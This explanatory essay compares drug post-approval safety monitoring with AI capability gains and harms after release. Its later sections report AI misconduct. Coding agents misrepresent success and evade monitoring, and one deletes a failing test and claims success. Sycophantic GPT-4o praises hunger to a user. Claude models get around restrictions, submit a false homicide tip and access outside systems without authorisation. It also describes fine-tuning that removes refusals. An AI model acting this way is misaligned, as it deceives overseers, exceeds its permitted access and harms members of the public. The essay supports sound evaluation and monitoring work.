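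In June 2025 the FDA ended a special safety programme for approved CAR-T therapies (FDA, 2025). The programme had required hospitals to obtain certification and keep immediate access to tocilizumab, a drug for cytokine release syndrome, the type of immune reaction that TGN1412 caused. The agency also shortened the monitoring period on the label, so patients now need to stay near a healthcare facility for at least two weeks. The earlier requirement was four weeks near a treatment centre (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*).

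Data on when the reaction starts support the change. OncLive's *FDA Removes REMS Programs* reports that among patients in ordinary care who had the reaction, 97 percent developed it by day 15, with a median of four days. Of the 15 who developed it later, only one had a reaction known to be severe. Two weeks is too short to detect any second cancers, however, and the FDA kept its requirement that manufacturers follow patients for 15 years.

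The wider gene therapy guidance has not changed in the same way, and the FDA lists the January 2020 version as final. Such long follow-up is hard to carry out because patients move from the trial to ordinary care and may change hospitals. At a 2026 meeting in Boston, a panel debated who should track them and how to pay for it (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026, *Who Should Track Gene Therapy Outcomes Long Term?*).

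### How later evidence changes doses and labels

Later trials that randomly assign patients to different doses, as Ratain recommended, provide the most direct evidence for changing a dose. Follow-up after approval is less useful for this because most patients receive the same approved dose, so it may reveal a new harm without showing whether a lower dose would prevent it. The FDA, for example, asked for new studies of lower doses of ceritinib.

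Registries record patients who receive a treatment, including those who stay well, so researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs. They can also compare treated patients with similar people who did not receive the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed to include 1,250 treated patients. By the rule of three, no liver events among them would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver events even without the drug, so they added comparison groups to check whether the drug caused additional ones.

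Doctors and patients can also report suspected side effects to regulators or companies. These reports can reveal a harm too rare for any trial to detect, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Suppose regulators receive ten reports of liver failure and estimate that 100,000 people have taken the drug. The reported rate is one in 10,000, but if doctors reported only one case in ten, the true rate is one in 1,000.

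For this reason, regulatory guidance advises against using reporting rates to state a side effect's frequency, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The guidance recommends the rule of three for side effects that never occurred in the trials. If none of 1,500 trial patients had the side effect, the upper limit on its frequency is one in 500. This may greatly overstate the risk, since a trial of that size would probably also have no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 20,000. A label based on this rule therefore gives a cautious upper limit rather than the actual rate.

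New evidence can also change what patients learn before they agree to treatment. In gene therapy trials, companies must tell investigators about newly identified risks and revise the consent documents. The FDA suggests wording about the leukaemias in the early immune deficiency trials, so that people considering treatment with a similar vector know that cancer may appear months or years later. This information can help future patients decide, but patients who have already received a one-time treatment learn of the risk too late to change their decision.

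### Why late events are harder to attribute

The longer investigators follow patients, the more illnesses they will see that would have happened anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 1 percent chance of a new cancer every year without treatment, and the treatment causes ten additional cases. If all ten occur in the first year, investigators would expect about 20 cancers that year instead of 10. If the ten are spread over 15 years, they would expect 160 in total instead of 150, ignoring deaths. Chance commonly shifts a count of 150 by about 12, so the additional cases would be easy to miss.

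The FDA warns that long follow-up is less informative when patients have a short life expectancy, several other illnesses or a history of chemotherapy or radiation. Many people who receive CAR-T therapy fit this description, and their earlier treatments can cause the same blood cancers that investigators are looking for.

Ratain worried that investigators would blame a drug for symptoms of the cancer, but the opposite mistake also occurs. Couey and colleagues describe a patient who had neurological symptoms about two years after a short course of immunotherapy. Doctors wrongly concluded that cancer had spread to the membranes around the brain and placed a device in the patient's head to deliver drugs. The patient passed through three hospital systems before doctors identified an immune-related disease. In another case, surgeons removed part of a man's colon before anyone recognised an inflammation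 that had appeared 23 months after treatment. A third patient developed a nerve disease three months after immunotherapy, and doctors blamed a newer cancer drug. Such mistakes make late toxicity look less common than it is.

With gene therapies, investigators have a better chance of finding the cause because they can look for the inserted DNA in the tumour. In a haemophilia trial, a patient developed liver cancer after receiving an AAV therapy. Investigators found little inserted vector in the tissue, the patient had several other risk factors, and they judged the therapy "highly unlikely" to be responsible, according to *The Arrival of Gene Therapy for Patients with Hemophilia A*.

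*Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* describes two patients who developed leukaemia three and five and a half years after gene therapy for sickle cell disease. The company halted its trials, but *Hematopoietic Stem Cell Gene-Addition/Editing Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* reports that further analysis found that insertion of the vector had not caused the cancers. Both patients were among the first seven treated, whose cells came from an earlier manufacturing process that yielded fewer long-lived stem cells. Those cells may have been under more pressure to divide, and the poor response to treatment may have put further stress on the bone marrow. The treatment could therefore have contributed to the cancers even though insertion of the vector did not cause them.

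Investigators can prepare for such cases by recording each patient's health before treatment, storing tissue and asking in advance for permission for a biopsy or autopsy. Immunotherapy leaves no inserted DNA to look for, so doctors usually have to rule out other causes one by one. Couey and colleagues recommend that trials keep collecting safety data after patients start another cancer treatment, and that they report onset relative to both the first and last doses. These practices would rarely settle the cause in an individual patient, but they would keep a record of late cases that some trials now exclude.

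## AI capabilities that appear after release

After release, an AI model may solve problems that it failed in the developer's tests. This can happen without any change to the model itself, because people can use it with different software, instructions and amounts of computing power. Sometimes they can also retrain the model.

Most of these gains resemble a drug's use-dependent harms. A longer test would not reveal them, so testers have to vary the conditions, ideally in the same ways that users later will.

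The table lists five ways to get more capability from a released model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain the model.

| Route | What changes | Who can do it | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding and tools | The software around the model, such as web search, memory and control loops | Anyone with access to the model | At release, with improvements for as long as people use the model |
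| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through further training on a smaller set of data | The developer, anyone who has the weights, and customers if the developer allows it | Once someone has collected the training data |
| More computation | How long the model works on an answer, or how many attempts it makes | Anyone who can pay | At release, spreading as prices fall |
| Better prompting | The written instructions | Any user | At release |
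| Combination | Other models share or check the work | Anyone with access to all the models | When the other models exist, which may be years later |

### Early estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure such gains. It estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the tools were equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training computation.

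"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (2023) reviews methods for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many more people could afford to improve a model than to build one. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

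Developers have since built several of these methods into their models. Current models often reason step by step without being prompted, and many learn to use tools during training. The 2023 gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a model released today could still improve.

### Scaffolding and tools

A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold runs the commands that the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. In the simplest common scaffold, ReAct, the model repeats this cycle until it finishes the task.

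The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared ReAct with the best scaffolds built by outside developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the gap on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the test has become too easy, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up with the newest models.

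However, METR's more recent *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found little benefit from two commercial coding scaffolds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, yet neither product clearly beat METR's general-purpose scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 percent of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5 percent. One possible reason is that people usually check in on these products' work, while METR's tasks allow no human help.

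*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects on a test of general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran five models with the ReAct scaffold and with two others that made the model plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points excluding runs with a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on these tasks.

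Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the gap. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably made a scaffold with a planning step more useful. The ReAct scaffold also had different web tools, but this matters less to a developer who wants to know what users might achieve, because users can change the tools too.

Results on coding tests fall between these extremes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the scaffold altered scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking.

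A scaffold can also make an existing ability cheaper to use. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public leaderboard results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for a particular test matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Other scaffold changes made some models worse. The researchers warn that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely tailored to their tests to work as well elsewhere.

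New scaffolds can appear soon after a model's release. DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and by the end of that month Perplexity had connected the model to its search product. In February, Perplexity launched a research tool apparently built on the same model, according to sources cited in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Existing scaffolds also change often. *Dont blame the LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI issued 518 versions of its Codex command-line tool in 293 days, or nearly two a day. Most of these changes were probably small, but the version used in a pre-release test will soon be out of date.

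### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so access to the weights largely determines who can do it. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer offers that service. The developer can keep training the model after testers have seen it. For example, AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

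Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and these models are not far behind the closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Fine-tuning can add a skill to a model or remove its refusal to use one it already has. AISI reports that people can remove refusals cheaply with basic techniques. A test of the released version may therefore greatly understate what the model can do. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model scored zero on one of the company's biology tests because it refused to answer.

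### More computation per answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on each task, and they count the task as failed if the model reaches the limit, even if it was close to a solution. The model's outcome on that task is unknown, like that of a patient who leaves a trial early, so counting it as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is.

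In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where the gain is in the test's own points.

| Test | Subject | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
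| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual token limits were already high. On HealthBench the limit was low, but additional tokens still did not help. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

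The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit many answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone who does not know the answer would probably benefit less than the averages suggest. For programming or hacking, though, a model can often check its own work by running the code.

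Cyber tasks show some of the largest gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token limit increased from 2.5 million to 50 million per task. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had described the longest task in its set as taking 12 hours. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a sixfold increase that stays within the range of the tasks.

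A low token limit affects the hardest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would take to do it. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Users can spend more tokens on the day of release, but many will wait until the price falls. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the price of a given level of performance typically drops about tenfold each year. At that rate, a result that costs 20 times too much today would become affordable in about 16 months (log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.3). Part of this fall probably comes from newer models, so the price of using any one released model may fall more slowly.

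### Better prompting

Prompting once produced large gains in capability. Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on many tests by as much as a more than ninefold increase in training computation would. Models that reason by default have less to gain from being asked to.

Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 198 difficult science questions with different prompts and settings. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but repeated runs with the same prompt varied about as much. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt now matters little on simple question-and-answer tests but can still matter a lot on long tasks that use tools.

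### Combining models

People can combine models so that one plans a task and another carries it out, or so that several propose answers and vote. They can also combine models to avoid safeguards, by dividing a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they judged how much their open-weight model would add to existing risks. Their baseline was a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, which represented what attackers could already obtain from closed models.

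There is little direct evidence on how much combining models improves performance. Gundlach and colleagues list calls to other models among a scaffold's functions, but their data cannot separate the effect of those calls from that of its other functions. Starace used the same model for every role. This gap is significant because a model may work best in combination with one that did not exist when the developer tested it.

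### Bringing later improvements into the test

Testers can look for these gains before release by doing what skilled users would do later. They can build a strong scaffold, raise the token limit and try several prompts. This work is called elicitation, and AISI published a protocol for it in July 2025.

Modest work on elicitation can greatly improve a model's performance. After AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure of a scaffold for cyber tasks, the same model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher and needed only about 13 percent as many tokens to solve a quarter of the tasks. Starace cites an earlier comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with much more. A developer who tested the model only with little elicitation would have missed almost half of the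 tasks it could solve.

Thorough tests take a lot of compute. AISI ran each of the 71 tasks in its main cyber set five times. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, this uses at most 0.9 billion tokens for each model, but with a limit of 50 million it could use up to 17.8 billion. AISI is trying to predict results at high limits from runs with lower limits, and to find the smallest limit that still gives a reliable answer.

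### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

For an open-weight model, testers must also consider fine-tuning, because the developer cannot stop it after release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious group could make to the model. Before releasing the two models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity.

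Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it on relevant tasks in each field using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model could search the web and, for cybersecurity, run commands on a computer. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

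Refusals fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability. Scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because the model refused less and partly because it had become more capable. The gains in cybersecurity were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers explain that the original model had not refused the cyber tasks, made little use of web search for them and had already been trained extensively to use tools.

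OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others, while the two scored about the same on outside tests. In cybersecurity, it did no better than o3 on any test. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, which contributed to the decision to release it.

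The study is a much stronger test than measuring refusals, but it does not establish an upper limit. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds simple and their tests mostly harmless substitutes for dangerous work. They did not combine gpt-oss with other models. They also compared it with open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, which made those models look weaker than they could be. This bias could exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, so it does not undermine their conclusion that the addition was small.

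### Methods nobody has invented yet

Even a thorough test can include only the methods its designers know. A team that tested a model before anyone had thought of step-by-step prompting could not have used it. Davidson and colleagues note that some methods work only on large enough models, so a method that fails on one generation may work on the next. The effects of known methods can also be hard to foresee, as Starace's failed prediction shows.

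More people also search for improvements after release. A testing team may have a few weeks, while thousands of developers can experiment with a popular model for years. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models that attempted AISI's main cyber set were still improving at 50 million tokens, so today's highest token limits don't show where the gains end.

A test may also be too easy to show later gains. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest cyber tasks, even with the low token limit, so a better scaffold could hardly raise either model's score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a similar problem at METR, where the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

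### Whether a safety margin is enough

Developers do not need to foresee every method of improving a model after release if they can estimate how much difference new methods will make. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the level of ability thought to be dangerous. The case for a buffer is strongest if later gains are modest, and there is good evidence that many are. Commercial scaffolds gave the models METR tested no clear advantage, and fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise its cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points. Developers also have a commercial reason to find easy improvements before release, which leaves fewer for others to find.

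METR allowed a margin for later improvements when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected the growth in time horizons six months ahead under aggressive assumptions and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Company policies can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 percent for its account of how it allows for later improvements. The company mentioned a safety buffer but gave little detail about which improvements it had assumed.

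A safety margin can be too small if the original test understated what the model could do. Suppose a developer wants safeguards in place before a model can complete three-hour cyber tasks, and allows for six months of progress. AISI had estimated that task lengths double every 4.7 months, which means a 2.4-fold increase in six months (2^(6/4.7)). The developer would then add safeguards once a model could complete tasks of about 74 minutes. The model that AISI measured at 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens would fall well below that threshold, but with 50 million tokens it could already complete four-hour tasks.

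Testing at the higher limit would have avoided this error. A margin is therefore more useful alongside strong elicitation than in place of it, because it then has to cover only the improvements that testers could not try. Its size should also depend on the task. A small margin for added computation may be enough for answering medical questions, where more tokens made almost no difference, but not for cyberattacks. Even a margin based on past gains in cyberattack tests may be too small, because newer models tend to benefit more from added computation than older ones did.

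The margin also has to last for as long as people can use the model. The developer of a closed model can test it again and restrict access if it has become too capable. Nobody can recall published weights, so a six-month margin for an open-weight model would cover only the first six months of improvements.

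## AI harms that appear after release

A released model can cause new harm without becoming more capable. Some failures are so rare that they appear only over a very large number of conversations. Other harms may build up over months of use, or arise because people use the system in ways its developer never tested.

### Rare failures and many users

If a chatbot fails dangerously once in every million conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 percent. The expected number of failures in a billion conversations is 1,000.

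| Failure rate | Chance of at least one in 10,000 tests | Expected in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 100 |

If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the rule of three implies that the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 300,000 failures. The developer would need about 3 million tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

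Such a failure can appear quickly once many people use a system. In April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. If each had one conversation a week, spread evenly over the week, they would reach a million conversations in about 20 minutes, so a one-in-a-million failure would probably occur within an hour of a full release.

Developers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by estimating the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the probabilities for n prompts are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

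1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for cumulative incidence, with prompts in place of treatment cycles. Much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers studied how the highest probability among the prompts grows as their number increases. They found that the magnitude of its logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

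For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
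|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 6.5% |

The researchers tested the method on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72 percent of the time.

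A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that records only whether a failure occurred would usually have given no warning. The forecasts rest on the ten worst prompts in each test, so they can vary a lot between sets of prompts. Even 90,000 prompts is far fewer than the billions that a popular model handles in a day. The most doubtful assumption is that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, because people find uses for a model that its testers did not consider.

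### Tests that differ from real use

A model may also behave differently in a test because of how it interprets the task. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. It examined how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

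When the researchers then told the models that they were in a test, the results did not change significantly. Telling them what the test was meant to measure changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The tests made the models look less safe than they were, which is the less dangerous error, but tests of other behaviour may not err in the same direction.

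Some failures in real use are far too common for a small test to miss by chance. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public dataset and from the work of Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and made serious attempts to evade monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

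At a failure rate of 2 percent, about 150 tests would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case. A developer could therefore find this failure before release with that many tests, provided the tasks resembled real work and someone checked the agent's claims against what it had done.

Before running a test, the testers also have to choose the input and define what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing, given a specific input. OpenAI missed a common fault in 2025 largely because it had not set up a test for it.

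### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

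The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on its standard test questions, and the results were generally good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it, and OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for it. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the experts' doubts.

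A larger trial with users might have made the mistake worse. If people like flattery, asking more of them would have made OpenAI more confident that the update was an improvement. A dose-escalation trial has the same weakness when its protocol leaves a serious side effect out of the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity.

The release began on April 24 and reached all users the next day. Users soon found worse problems than flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT praised hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

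By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the release began. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own computers.

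OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was expert judgement and the user data looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to announce even small updates. It acknowledged that its tests would still miss some problems.

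The company had also failed to keep up with how people used ChatGPT. It wrote that many had begun to ask for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage when someone is asking whether to stop taking a medicine than when they are planning a holiday. The harm was therefore partly use-dependent, even though the update was sycophantic from the first day.

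*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, gave as another reason that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer and may be a poor guide to whether months of such answers are good for them.

### Dependence and other effects of long use

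Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the harm that most closely resembles a late-onset toxicity. It could take months to develop, and no test of single answers would reveal it. Some people use products designed as companions, while others come to treat a general chatbot as a companion.

The most relevant controlled study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those with a free choice, but tended to depend less on the chatbot.

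In the more widely quoted finding, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

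*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, including in a week-long study. Dependence remains a concern, because something that relieves loneliness today could still lead a person to see less of their friends over a year. Neither the one-week study nor the four-week one lasted long enough to find out. Four weeks is the observation window in many cancer trials, but it is short for a harm that may build up over many months.

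The trial was also too small to measure uncommon reactions well. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include one or two such users, while a population of 500 million users would include 750,000. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these signs.

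Surveys and usage records cover many more people than randomised trials but provide weaker evidence about cause. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. To find out whether loneliness comes before heavy use or after it, researchers would need to measure people's loneliness before they began using a chatbot and follow them for a year or more.

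Lawsuits describe the most serious harms. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Press reports describe other people in crisis, and Georgetown Law wrote its *Tech Brief* on sycophancy in response to one such article in the New York Times. If detailed conversation records show that a chatbot gave dangerous answers to someone in distress, that is reason enough to fix it, even though the records cannot establish what would have happened without the chatbot or how often such cases occur.

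Loneliness and depression are also common among people who never use a chatbot, so late effects are hard to attribute to chatbot use, just as Ratain found late effects hard to attribute in cancer trials. Controlled studies have not yet established that prolonged use causes lasting dependence, but they have been too short to rule it out.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards sometimes become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A user might take weeks to reach the length at which this happens, but a developer could simulate a conversation of that length in much less time. Testing for this harm therefore requires longer conversations rather than a longer wait before release. User dependence is harder to study because a person's habits change over months, and nobody can speed that up.

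### Delay in onset and delay in detection

A harm can be discovered late because it took time to develop or because nobody noticed it sooner. Onset delay is the time from first use to the harm, and detection delay is the time from the harm to its discovery. A longer observation window helps with onset delay, but shortening detection delay requires checking the records more often or knowing better what to look for.

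Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how long detection can take. On October 9, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases where its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. All of these cases arose in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, not public use. They are evidence of how well a developer monitors its own models, but they provide little evidence of how often released models cause harm.

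The cases fell into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task.

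In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms.

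The police department's website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates of the events that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the false tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
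| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of it was detection delay, and Anthropic took the other nine days to call the police after discovering the tip. The onset delay was close to zero because the model submitted the tip during the task. An automatic alert whenever the model submitted a form on a real website might have revealed the problem that night, but running the test for another two months would not have revealed it any sooner.

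A more serious set of incidents, also during evaluations, took even longer to detect. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. It added that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

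In August, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of records containing a fourth incident. The incident dated from January and had gone undetected for at least six months. Searching more places had roughly doubled the longest known delay. Known delays likely understate how long incidents go undetected, because they leave out the incidents that nobody has found.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that few similar incidents remained in those records, although the scan could find only the signs its designers chose. The false police tip, which Anthropic considers much less serious, became known about three weeks after the company published these results.

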